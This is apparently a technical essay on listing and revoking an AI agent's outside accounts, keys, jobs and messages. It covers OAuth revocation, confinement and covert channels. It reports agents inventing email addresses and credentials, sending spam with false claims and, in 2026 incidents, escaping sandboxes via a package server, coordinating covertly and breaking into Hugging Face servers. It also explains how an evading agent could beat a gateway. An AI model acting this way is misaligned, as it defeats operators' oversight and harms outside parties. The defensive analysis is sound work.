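A service's terms may also forbid automated registration. GitHub's terms, for example, have long required a human to create each account, though they allow a "machine account" that a person sets up and takes responsibility for. For such services, the owner should register once and give the agent limited access. This takes the owner a few minutes, but the account belongs to them from the start, so they don't have to take it over later. If the agent registers anyway, the service may close the account without warning, and the owner could lose the subscriber list with it.

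Disabling an agent's email aliases stops the messages but leaves open every account registered with them. Keys still work, paid plans still renew, and the operator can no longer receive a reset link. An operator can cause the same problem by accident by cancelling a forwarding service. Letting a domain lapse is worse, because whoever registers it next can receive the reset messages and take over the accounts. Each alias therefore has to keep working until the account registered with it is closed.

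### The AI Village

The AI Village, a continuing experiment run by the non-profit Sage, has given AI agents their own accounts on the open internet since April 2025. The agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as organising an event or selling merchandise. The project began with four agents, and by August 2026 it had 27 in the main group and 11 in a second one, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*.

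AI Village's organisers follow the contractor model closely. According to the project's FAQ, each new agent gets a GitHub account and a Google Workspace account, which includes email. Some agents have used the Google login to join Substack, Twitter and Printful, a supplier of printed merchandise. The organisers can therefore look for an agent's registrations in its Google account and mailbox. The agents' websites are harder to separate because the agents deploy them with one shared Cloudflare token, and Cloudflare's record of that token can't by itself show which agent made a change.

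The experiment also shows why an operator shouldn't rely on agents' memory or notes for a list of their accounts. AI Village reports that an agent sometimes stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never posts there again. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how OpenAI's o3 model got stuck while trying to create a Twitter account and made up a placeholder username and password. Tekofsky found that o3 often forgot later that it had invented such details. On another occasion, o3 insisted that it owned a survey account that belonged to a different agent.

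Email caused the most trouble. Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 messages, most containing false claims, to charities and games journalists. The agents had invented most of the addresses, and Tekofsky estimates that only a few dozen messages reached a person. An operator who counted the sent messages without checking for delivery failures would therefore greatly overestimate the number of people contacted.

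In December 2025 the organisers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, records that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators in five days, and that complaints followed. The programmer Rob Pike received one of the emails on Christmas Day. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's published transcripts to reconstruct how it was sent. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the details of a code change and wrote the message over several sessions. It then confirmed that the message had been sent by checking that its sent folder had grown from 58 items to 59.

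By the definitions used here, that email was enumerable and traceable. The sender's address included the names of the model and the project, and an outsider could work out to the second when the email was sent. But the email could not be revoked, and Pike was furious. The address also misled some people. Willison saw complaints that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was emailing strangers, although Anthropic had no part in the experiment. A model's name is a poor name for an agent because many operators use the same model, and one operator may run several copies of it, as the Village later did with Claude Opus 4.5. An address such as shop1@shop.example at least points to whoever is responsible.

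The organisers responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited email, and later introduced an approval tool. Before contacting a stranger, an agent must submit the recipient and the text for a person to approve. It needs no approval to reply to people who write first or to contact AI agents outside the project. When the organisers refuse a request, they tell the agent not to send the message. This is a form of cooperative admission, so the list of approved messages is complete only if the agents obey.

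Willison first thought the organisers should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of changing the agents' instructions. He then realised that an agent with a browser and open internet access could register for free webmail elsewhere. The mailbox the organisers control would not show messages from that address or any accounts the agent opened with it. The egress proxy has to prevent this by limiting form submissions.

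## Revoking an agent's outside access in bulk

If the proxy is enforced, the integrations record identifiers, and every account has an alias, the shop's owner should have a list of all twelve effects. According to the argument for a gateway, the owner can then revoke in bulk whatever is still revocable. In practice, though, one action at the broker only stops the agent from using its accounts. Whatever the agent set up at the three services keeps working until somebody ends it there.

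Vendors mostly advertise a single switch for revoking an agent's outside access. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, promises that its agent gateway can revoke access instantly, whereas an ordinary gateway would require new keys in every connected application. Okta offers the gateway only as a research release. Dodds (2026) points out in *How to revoke AI agent access in one place* that people hesitate to revoke a token shared by several agents, even in an emergency. Kody, the product Dodds's post promotes, gives each agent a separate connection with its own revoke button.

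### Six steps and the reasons for their order

1. **Stop the agent.** Otherwise it can create new keys while the owner deletes the old ones. The owner also has to stop any agents it started and cancel any writes that are waiting in a queue, as they do in GitHub's workflows. Before discarding the agent's memory and working environment, the owner should save a copy, because the notes may contain a password that nobody recorded elsewhere.
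2. **Freeze the broker's entries.** The broker stops attaching the secrets, but the owner can still read them. This cuts off any program that the owner missed in step 1.
3. **Reconcile the records.** The owner compares the gateway's log with the alias mailbox, then logs in to each service and checks its own lists of keys, webhooks, jobs and connected applications. This has to happen before any account closes, because the lists may disappear with the account.
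4. **Revoke keys and grants at each service.** The owner changes the password and ends other sessions, then deletes the keys and disconnects other applications, and only then removes the webhook and the job. In the opposite order, somebody with an old session or key could put the job back.
5. **Close the accounts through the alias mailbox.** The owner first takes down the public post and exports the subscriber list. Services often send a confirmation link to the registered address before they close an account.
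6. **Retire the aliases and delete the frozen secrets.** The owner waits until every service has confirmed the closure and any period for reopening the account has passed. Until then, the alias is the way back in.

OAuth shows most clearly why secrets should be frozen before they are deleted. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for cancelling a token. The request must include the token, and the sender must identify itself as the client that received it. If the broker has deleted its only copy, the owner can't send the request and has to rely on the service having a settings page for cancelling tokens. Some brokers have no way to freeze an entry. In Anthropic's broker, for example, archiving a credential destroys the secret. With such a broker, the owner has to withdraw the agent's permission to use the credential instead, or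 save the secret somewhere safe before archiving it.

A success reply to a request to revoke a token doesn't prove that the token was cancelled, because the service sends the same code when it doesn't recognise the token. A request with a mistyped token therefore also appears to work. Under the standard, clients are not supposed to use a token after that reply, so the owner should check the account's list of authorised applications for the connection instead of trying the token. If the service replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the owner has to assume that the token still works and try again later.

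The leftovers keep running while the records are reconciled, which can take hours. If the script has been mailing the wrong text to subscribers and tomorrow is Friday, the owner should note the job's identifier and settings and pause the job right after step 2.

### What happens to the twelve effects

| Effect | After the owner freezes or deletes the broker's secrets | After the owner revokes items and closes the accounts |
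|---|---|---|
| 3 accounts | Open, but the agent can't log in | Closed |
| 2 API keys | Valid for anyone with a copy | Should no longer work |
| 1 webhook | Still passes on new subscribers | Should be gone |
| 1 scheduled job | Still runs every Friday | Should be gone |
| 1 public post | Still visible | Gone, if the site lets the owner delete it |
| 4 sent emails | In the recipients' mailboxes | In the recipients' mailboxes |

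The broker's switch ends the agent's access to three accounts but doesn't end any of its twelve effects. Closing the three accounts should end seven of the effects, and deleting the post would end an eighth. Closing accounts is as close as the shop can get to revoking effects in bulk. If an agent had left 300 effects at 20 services, the shop would have to close 20 accounts, which is tedious but possible.

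Services differ in what they do with keys, jobs and posts when an account closes. GitHub deletes a closed personal account's repositories, along with any scheduled jobs in them. But it has long kept the account's issues and comments in other people's projects and attributed them to a placeholder user called "ghost". If the shop's agent asked its question in somebody else's project, closing the account first would leave the question visible and the owner unable to edit it.

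Jobs and keys may belong to something other than the account that created them. In Kody, scheduled jobs and webhooks run as the person who turned them on, and Dodds writes that the system checks that person's current access, so removing the person should stop the jobs. In Slack, a bot's token belongs to the installed app and can keep working after a company deactivates the employee who installed it. An operator who deactivated an agent's Slack account could easily assume that its bot had stopped too. It is therefore worth deleting keys and jobs one by one in step 4, even if closing the account might have ended them.

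### How long access lasts after a revocation

Many services issue OAuth tokens in pairs. Software attaches the access token to each request and, when it expires, uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one. The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires services that adopt it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens.

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how services check access tokens. Some tokens are references that the service looks up with the issuer at every request, so a revoked token fails at the next request. Others are self-contained. They include the permissions and the issuer's signature, so the service can check them without contacting the issuer. Unless the issuer has another way to notify the service, a revoked self-contained token works until it expires. If such tokens last an hour and the owner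 revokes access at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for another 30 minutes on average and an hour at most.

Requests to revoke an access token fail at the email service Resend, according to its manual page *Revoke Token*. The printing service ezeep doesn't support revoking access tokens either, but its *Token Revocation* page says they expire within an hour. At services like these, an operator should revoke the refresh token and wait for the access tokens to expire. Where a service can cancel access tokens, the standard recommends that revoking the refresh token also cancel every access token from the same grant. Cancelling the refresh token when an access token is revoked is optional, so an operator who revokes only an access token may leave a refresh token that can replace it within seconds.

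Shorter access token lifetimes reduce the wait for a revocation to take effect, but Microsoft found that they made its applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. It instead uses continuous access evaluation, which was previewed in October 2020 and generally released in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Services such as Exchange Online subscribe to warnings from Entra, Microsoft's login system. If an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra notifies the service, which then rejects the account's access tokens even if they haven't expired. The warning can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

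Microsoft also lets access tokens last up to 28 hours in these sessions, instead of the usual hour, because it relies on the warnings to end access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a warning doesn't arrive, a token can keep working for more than a day.

The speed of revocation also depends on what the administrator changes. Disabling an account triggers a warning, but removing it from a group may not take effect for up to a day. Fast revocation doesn't cover guest accounts, including any that a company has given to an outside agent.

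Agents often sign in as applications rather than as people. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that when an administrator marks an application as compromised, Entra revokes its access without waiting for its tokens to expire. This works only for tokens with a particular marker, and the administrator needs a separate policy to stop people from signing in to the application again.

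### Passing a revocation on to other companies

The Shared Signals Framework standardises such warnings so that different companies' systems can exchange them. When a company disables an agent's account, the company's login system sends a signed message that identifies the account and the event. The receiving service checks the signature, finds the account's open sessions and ends them. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines many of the events and explicitly covers "robotic users".

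The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, finalized the framework in September 2025. Its *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) describes a test the next month of eight implementations, including ones from Google, IBM and Okta. Adoption has been slower among the services that would have to act on the messages. WorkOS's *Continuous access evaluation and B2B SaaS. Here's what to build* (2026) reported in July that Okta could send the messages, that Google Workspace was still testing its receiver with selected customers, and that most business software had nothing comparable. An additional profile, meant to help implementations work together, was under final review until September 2026, when the working group decided to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*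 (2026).

A company can also make its login system approve each connection between applications. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe this method, known as cross-app access. Suppose a company's agent needs a chat service that already trusts the company's login system:

1. The agent's software asks the login system for permission to use the chat service on behalf of an employee.
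2. If company policy allows it, the login system issues a short-lived, signed grant.
3. The software presents the grant to the chat service, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.
4. The chat service should not issue a refresh token, so the software needs a valid grant each time it wants another access token.

When an administrator withdraws permission, the login system issues no more grants, but access tokens that the chat service has already issued can still work. In the draft's examples, a grant lasts 300 seconds and an access token lasts 24 hours. Software that obtained a grant just before the withdrawal could exchange it for an access token in the grant's final second and keep access for 24 hours and five minutes. A service can choose shorter lifetimes, so an operator should find out the real figures before relying on this method in an emergency.

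Parecki and colleagues' specification is still a draft, due to expire in November 2026 unless they renew it, but companies already use it. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the version for MCP was stable. The MCP project named Okta as the first login provider to support it and listed seven services, including Asana, Canva and Figma. WorkOS's *Three identity vendors shipped the same agent access pattern in eight days* (2026) covers launches by Okta, Auth0 and Descope in August and September. Okta was then still the only login provider that companies could use to manage Claude's connections with this method. WorkOS sells related products, so its enthusiasm for the method warrants some caution, but its list of gaps is useful. For example, the developers of MCP's official Java software declined to add support.

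None of these standards helps the shop's owner much, because the agent registered through public sign-up pages. The two API keys don't need refreshing, so they will work until somebody deletes them or the services cancel them.

### Revoking is not reversing

Revocation prevents further use of an account or key but doesn't undo earlier uses. Rollback recovery, a method for restarting programs after a crash, has a similar limit. The programs regularly save their state and may log the messages they exchange. After a crash, they return to a consistent earlier state and continue from there. If one program returns to a state from before it sent a message, the program that received the message can go back too, but a printer or a cash machine can't. The system must therefore hold back each output to the outside world until no crash could return it to a state from before that output. Computer scientists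 call this the output-commit problem.

In rollback recovery, the system holds output until it has safely stored enough information to recreate the state that produced it. An agent's operator has a harder time judging when to release output, because the agent may have made a bad decision even if its state was recorded perfectly. The gateway could hold the four emails until the owner has read them, or delay them for an hour so that the owner can cancel. This works well for messages that don't need an answer, but poorly for the question on the code host, since the agent is waiting for a reply. It can't work for the sign-ups, because every later step depends on them.

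Database researchers developed a different approach for work that can't wait until the end. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction, which would delay shorter ones by holding database resources, into a sequence of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between the steps. Each step Tᵢ that might need undoing has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If the saga stops after step j, the database runs Cⱼ, then Cⱼ₋₁, and so on back to C₁.

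Revoking access in reverse order suits the shop, because the owner can't delete a key from an account that no longer exists. But the six-step procedure deletes the code host's key before the job, even though the agent created the key first. A saga's compensation deals with failed work, but an operator may also have to stop a stranger who is still using a copy of the key.

Compensating transactions correct the result of an earlier action without restoring the state before it. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, they are meant to undo work that has already affected other transactions, without undoing those as well. For example, if the agent imported a list of invalid addresses, the owner could delete those addresses and keep the customers who subscribed afterwards.

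If the owner sends each of the four businesses an apology for the agent's email, the shop will have sent eight messages that nobody can revoke. A person should therefore send the apologies, and they should go into the same record as the agent's emails so that nobody sends them again.

### Estimating how much the records missed

An operator can revoke only the effects they know about. Coverage is the share of an agent's external effects that appear in the operator's records. The operator can't calculate it directly, because the total includes effects that nobody recorded, but can estimate it by planting test effects or by comparing two sets of records.

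A tester plants test effects by creating harmless accounts, keys and posts from inside the sandbox, using different tools, without telling the person who will compile the list. If 18 of 20 appear on the list, the estimated coverage is 90 percent. This estimate is rough because there are so few tests, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. Even a perfect score leaves doubt, because if the records omitted one effect in seven, all 20 tests would still appear about 5 percent of the time. The tests also cover only the routes the tester thought of, and an agent may find others.

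Comparing two records uses a method that biologists developed for counting animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For an agent, the two catches could be the registrations in the gateway's log and those in the alias mailbox. The following numbers are an invented illustration:

| | In the mailbox | Not in the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
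| In the gateway's log | 24 | 16 |
| Not in the gateway's log | 6 | Unknown |

The log contains 40 registrations and the mailbox contains 30, with 24 in both. The log therefore contains 80 percent of the mailbox's registrations. If it also contains 80 percent of all registrations, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The owner knows of 24 + 16 + 6 = 46 registrations from the two records together, or 92 percent of the estimated total, so about four are missing from both.

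The calculation assumes that appearing in one record doesn't make a registration more or less likely to appear in the other. In practice, a large, well-known service is more likely both to have an integration and to send a confirmation email, while an obscure site may do neither. If the agent also opened 20 accounts at obscure sites that appear in neither record, the true total would be 70, but the estimate would still be 50, because those accounts don't change any of the three known numbers.

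Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If a website removes the tag from an alias, the owner may fail to match the site's email with its entry in the log. With 20 matches instead of 24, the formula gives 60. Failed sign-ups left in the log also inflate the total. An operator can reduce these errors by checking each unmatched entry at the service. The operator can also add a record with different weaknesses, such as the card statement, which shows paid plans even if the service never sent an email.

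The estimate is most misleading when an agent deliberately evades both records. An agent that registers through a route the gateway doesn't record, using its own webmail address, can open any number of accounts without changing the estimate. An operator can therefore use the method to find out how much is missing from a careless agent's records, but a high figure is no evidence that an agent isn't hiding accounts.

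## Side channels the gateway does not record

An agent needs a path that the gateway doesn't cover to open accounts that neither record contains. An enforced proxy closes the direct paths but leaves side channels, through which an agent can affect or inform the outside world without a faithful record at the gateway. Some side channels leave no log entry, and others leave an ordinary-looking entry that omits what the request did.

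### The confinement problem

This problem predates AI agents. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, as the shop might run a stranger's tax software on its accounts. The operating system can stop the program from reading anything else, but the program may still pass the accounts to its author. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. Unlike a malfunction, which shows up in wrong results, a leak generally leaves no sign.

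Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories, and each has a counterpart for agents:

- A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, either at once or later. For an agent, this could be a shared folder, a team wiki or a cache of downloaded software.
- A legitimate channel is an output that the program has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for running the program, because the amount could encode some of the data. The wording of the shop's newsletter could do the same.
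- A covert channel is something that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. The times at which an agent sends its requests are another example.

Lampson requires a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it can't keep information from one call to the next. An operator can approximate this by giving each run its own writable storage, deleting it afterwards, and making shared material read-only, so that two runs can't pass information through a folder. Lampson thought the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage. For example, a cache counts as storage if one run's downloads change what the next run finds there. Separate storage doesn't stop an agent from leaving a file of notes in an outside account, though a gateway that records operations would at least list the file.

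For the other two categories, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, and the program's owner could refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity to hide the real pattern. An agent's operator can apply the same idea by fixing the format of messages and the times the gateway sends them.

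In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information the covert channels could carry.

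### How much a permitted request can carry

A free choice among k options carries log₂ k bits, so n such choices carry n × log₂ k bits. If an agent may send 10,000 requests a day and can freely choose among eight permitted destinations for each, the requests could carry 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 bits a day. That is 3,750 bytes, or roughly 600 words of English. The gateway would log all 10,000 requests, each to a permitted destination.

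This figure is an upper limit for that one kind of choice, because an agent with real work to do can't choose most of its destinations freely, and the channel works only if someone outside can see the choices. The formula is still useful for comparing limits. Halving the number of requests halves the capacity to 15,000 bits, while halving the number of destinations reduces it only to 20,000.

An agent that can reach only one destination cannot signal through its choice of destination, but it can still signal through other choices. Zhao and colleagues list four: when to make a call, how long to make an output, whether to call at all, and which of several acceptable wordings to use. To counter most of these, they propose that the gateway send requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to a fixed size, restrict messages to templates, and limit the number of requests. They accept that some channel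 capacity will remain and aim to make it small enough to measure and monitor.

Suppose the shop's gateway sends at most one request a minute, always to the same service and with the same size and wording. The agent can still choose whether to send a request each minute, which lets it signal 1,440 bits (180 bytes) a day. The gateway could hide that choice by sending dummy requests in the empty minutes, but these would burden a service the operator doesn't own, and a dummy sign-up would itself be an external effect.

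According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992), the US Defense Department's criteria for some classes of secure system prohibited storage channels that carried more than one bit per second, and required the audit system to be able to record the use of any that carried more than a tenth of a bit per second. Under these criteria, the 30,000 bits a day, or about 0.35 bits per second, would be allowed, but the audit system would have to be able to record the channel's use.

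Proctor and Neumann think tolerating slow channels is a mistake, because a slow channel only postpones the damage. In one of their examples, each answer to a yes-or-no question takes about 17 minutes to arrive and is wrong a quarter of the time. By repeating the question, a spy can still be 99 percent sure of the answer after about five hours.

How much this objection matters depends on the size of the secret. A list of 10,000 email addresses, at 25 bytes each, would take 67 days to send at 3,750 bytes a day and nearly four years at 180 bytes a day. A 40-byte API key would take about 15 minutes at the higher rate and just over five hours at the lower one. Padding and pacing therefore protect a large customer list quite well but hardly protect a key, which is better protected by a credential broker.

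Proctor and Neumann believed that designers could eliminate covert channels by giving each level of secrecy its own processors and sharing only specially designed disks and network equipment. An operator can apply part of this idea by keeping the most confidential data on agents with no outside access. An agent that must use outside services can't be isolated this way.

### Why a leak need not leave an object behind

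The confinement problem is about preventing information leaks, which is different from listing the accounts, keys, jobs and posts an agent has created. An operator needs a complete list of these to clean up after the agent.

Suppose the shop's gateway sends only well-formed operations to the three approved services, and the agent is trying to open an account at a fourth, a video site. The agent can freely choose only the order of its requests. Over a day, it could use that order to encode a complete sign-up form. The video site would not create an account, because it never receives the form and has no reason to monitor the agent's requests to other companies. The gateway does leak information, since anyone who could see the requests and knew the code could read the form, but the owner's list of accounts is still complete.

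A signal therefore leads to an unrecorded object only if a receiver notices it, can interpret it, and is able and willing to create the object. This is why Zheng and Yang can require a valid permit for every external effect and also say, without contradiction, that their design doesn't prevent covert channels. They treat a proposed action, its approval and its outside effect as separate events, and the permit controls the last one, but a leak may occur without any such event.

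One cooperating receiver could be enough for an agent to act through a side channel. A program on a rented server could watch for the signal, decode it and open the account at the video site. Proctor and Neumann note that an untrusted program may also be able to use a covert channel to contaminate trusted data when the system prevents it from doing so openly.

The objection is correct, so the distinction can't guarantee a complete list. But it does let the operator ask a more manageable question, which is where the receiver would come from. If the agent creates the receiver itself, it has to do so through the gateway. For example, a job at the code host that waits for outside instructions would be on the owner's list. Its second-order effects would not be, but the owner could end them by deleting the job.

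If the receiver belongs to an attacker who has misled the agent, the attacker probably doesn't need the agent's help to open an account, since they could open one themselves. They are more likely to want the shop's data, or a key that lets them create objects in the shop's existing accounts. A leaked key can therefore lead to lasting effects that the gateway never records. The broker prevents this for the keys it holds, but not for keys the agent found elsewhere or received in a reply.

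If an agent deliberately evades control and has an accomplice outside the gateway, the gateway can reduce how much the agent tells the accomplice, but it can't list what the accomplice does. The accomplice can be an ordinary website that acts on a request that looks like a read, or a helpful person who acts on a message without knowing the agent's purpose.

### Reads that change something

Limiting an agent to GET requests outside the approved services relies on HTTP's distinction between safe and unsafe methods. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines these methods, classifies a method as safe if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, but the server may still change something when it receives a GET request. The standard's example is a click on an advertisement, which often charges the advertiser.

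Some websites put an action in the address, such as "page?do=delete". Fielding makes the website's owner responsible for disabling such actions when they arrive by a safe method such as GET. A GET request is therefore safe only if the website follows this rule, and a gateway can't check whether it does.

In May 2005, many websites turned out to have links that changed data when loaded. Google had released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by loading the pages behind links before anyone clicked on them. Users of Backpack, an online organiser made by the software company 37signals, began reporting that their pages were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, explained that the program was following every link on a page, including the ones marked "delete", and ignoring the pop-up that asked users to confirm. 37signals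 added code to block it.

Developers disagreed about who was at fault. The standard of the time said that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything but retrieve a page, and Willison argued that this wording allowed exceptions for good reasons. He thought putting delete links behind a login was a reasonable exception, but became less sure after reading his readers' comments. An agent's operator can't rely on the convention to prevent harm, because Google's program followed it and people still lost their pages.

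By October 2005, Google Web Accelerator did not preload encrypted pages or links with a question mark in the address, according to Google's help text as quoted in *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005). The question mark usually introduces extra instructions to the server. An agent that skipped encrypted pages today would have almost nothing to read. A gateway could block addresses with question marks except on approved services, but this would break many sites' search pages and miss any action whose address has no question mark.

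A more useful precaution is to read without logging in. Signal v. Noise described public pages as much less vulnerable, because it's hard to destroy anything through them. A broker that attaches the owner's login to every request to a host removes that protection. If the shop's agent explores the newsletter service's settings by following links, it may delete something, as the accelerator did. The operator can avoid this by having the broker attach the login only to named operations.

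The gateway can also serve the agent pages from a cache. A request that the cache answers never reaches the website, so it can't change anything there. The gateway still has to fetch pages that aren't in the cache, and confirmation links work only if the website receives the visit. The gateway can treat opening such a link as a write and record it as part of the registration.

Even a read request that follows the rules may create a page on the server. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, proposes a safe (read-only) method for queries too long to fit in an address. The server may respond by creating a page that repeats the query when fetched, and returning its address. The page may be temporary, and a gateway that examines replies could record the address, but an operator who logs only unsafe methods would miss it.

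### People and other agents as intermediaries

Under Lampson's transitivity rule, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. An operator can apply this to agents by putting every agent that shop-1 can contact behind a gateway. Suppose instead that another of the shop's agents has open internet access, and shop-1 asks it to set up a customer survey. The gateway would log the request, but no list of effects would include the survey account.

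The rule can't apply to people. An agent that can't complete a step may ask the owner to do it, for example by opening an account at the video site and pasting the key into the chat. The owner does this in their own browser, so the gateway records only the conversation, and the account is missing from the list even though no one broke the rule. Staff who do something on an agent's behalf should therefore use that agent's alias and add the account to the same task record. If they forget to add it, mail sent to the alias may still reveal the account.

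Outsiders may also act on the agent's messages. One of the four neighbouring businesses might respond to the agent's email by advertising the newsletter on its own website. Whether the agent caused that advertisement is debatable, since a person decided to publish it. Either way, the advertisement belongs to the neighbour, so the shop could only ask them to remove it.

An operator can narrow this channel by limiting whom the agent may contact, using fixed templates, or requiring approval for each message. Templates also make it harder for the agent to persuade anyone of anything unusual, but they would not work for a question about a broken script. An openly worded request is easier to investigate than a covert signal because the log contains the text and the recipient, and the owner can ask the recipient what happened next.

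### A compromised gateway

Lampson's rules assume that the customer trusts the supervisor, the part of the operating system that controls all other programs, because nothing else can confine it. A gateway requires the same trust, and it has to process web pages and replies that an attacker may have written.

Zhao and colleagues describe several ways their own design could fail. The component that checks requests might approve one it should refuse, the gateway might expose a credential or a raw network connection, or an undocumented interface in a software library might give agents a way out. They recommend dividing the checking component into isolated parts, such as one for web requests and another for files. They also recommend signing the libraries so the system can detect tampering.

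The damage also depends on which part an attacker controls. In Zheng and Yang's design, an attacker who steals the key that originally grants authority can defeat every guarantee that depends on that key. An attacker who steals the key of one intermediate component can impersonate only that component, and the remaining checks still apply.

The worst case for an operator's list is an attacker who controls both the log and the broker, because they could create objects with the owner's credentials without logging them. Hash chaining can't reveal entries that nobody wrote, so the operator would have to compare the log with the services' own lists and the alias mailbox. The mailbox therefore needs to be on a separate system with a separate login, even though the gateway has to read some of its messages.

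### What remains for each kind of agent

If an operator applies these countermeasures, the remaining problems depend on whether the agent is careless, misled by hostile text or deliberately evading control.

| Side channel | Careless agent | Misled agent | Evading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Old notes in outside accounts that confuse a later run | Hostile text in outside accounts that a later run reads | Deliberate notes to later runs in outside accounts |
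| Covert signals | Almost nothing, since it has no reason to send any | Slow leaks to the attacker | Slow leaks, and unlisted objects if a receiver exists |
| Reads that change something | Accidental changes through live links | Links that an attacker chose for their effects | Any live page that acts on a read |
| People and other agents | Steps that somebody completes by hand and forgets to record | Requests that an attacker worded | People it persuades, and agents without a gateway |
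| Compromised gateway | Errors that lose log entries | A false log, if the attack reaches the gateway | A false log, if the agent finds a flaw |

Padding and pacing are mostly wasted effort if the agent is only careless. The operator would do better to remove credentials from ordinary reads and record what people do on the agent's behalf. Padding and pacing become worthwhile when the agent handles a lot of confidential data and the operator fears an attacker or the agent itself. If the agent is trying to evade the gateway, the operator can claim a complete list only by assuming that nobody outside, and no website that acts on reads, is creating objects for the agent.

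## How much operators could list after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI companies and a government testing institute learned that agents in their tests had entered or changed other people's systems, and investigators had to work out what the agents had done. The incidents show how much of this operators could list, from which records, and how long after the events.

Most of the agents were being trained or tested, often with safeguards switched off, and some were told to hack a practice target. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent, such as the shop's, would break into anything.

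### A package server that became a way out

OpenAI trains and tests its models in isolated containers. Two services stood between these containers and the internet. Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog and run by OpenAI, fetched software so that containers didn't have to contact public sites. WebCache let some workloads read web content under central controls. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the risks these controls were meant to address included "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". OpenAI had therefore already built part of a gateway, partly to show which model did what.

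Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so operators could tell that some agent had written a file to the server, but not which one. Artifactory could also reach the internet, and a flaw let agents use it to send requests to other sites. Under Anderson's rule, the server was part of the checking mechanism and had to be as tamper-proof as the rest of it.

Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another on the server, which became a message board. OpenAI later traced the first file an agent wrote there to April 20 and the first message to May 12. Its staff had three warnings before the worst of the incident:

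- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admits that the leaders who handled the July 5 response were not aware of the board or its significance.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders linked it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
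- On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked Artifactory offline, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands.

In its July 5 response, OpenAI took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then removed the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilt the server. In its account of the response, OpenAI mentions no search for things the agents had left elsewhere. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server.

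By then, some of the agents' work was already on other companies' machines. On May 26, agents using WebCache had found six exposed tokens belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and publish small programs that relayed web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

OpenAI's timeline dates these effects to the minute, with the first file written to an outside platform at 20:04 UTC, the request to create a repository at 20:15 and the first relay program at 20:49. It describes the file write as "logged via WebCache". Three months later, OpenAI could still name the site, the kind of object and the time, which is the best evidence in the incident for sending traffic along a recorded path. The same entries show that a log is of limited use if nobody checks it, because a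 service meant for reading web content had passed on requests that created things.

### Nine days to connect two investigations

On July 10, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. On some servers, they also left a program that kept fetching new instructions, and they registered an outside machine on Hugging Face's private network.

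OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to review the agents' behaviour (METR, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that 700 of the agents joined the attack. They could make these counts only because the messages and the agents' transcripts survived.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An operator with a list of its agents' external effects could have searched it for Hugging Face's name that day.

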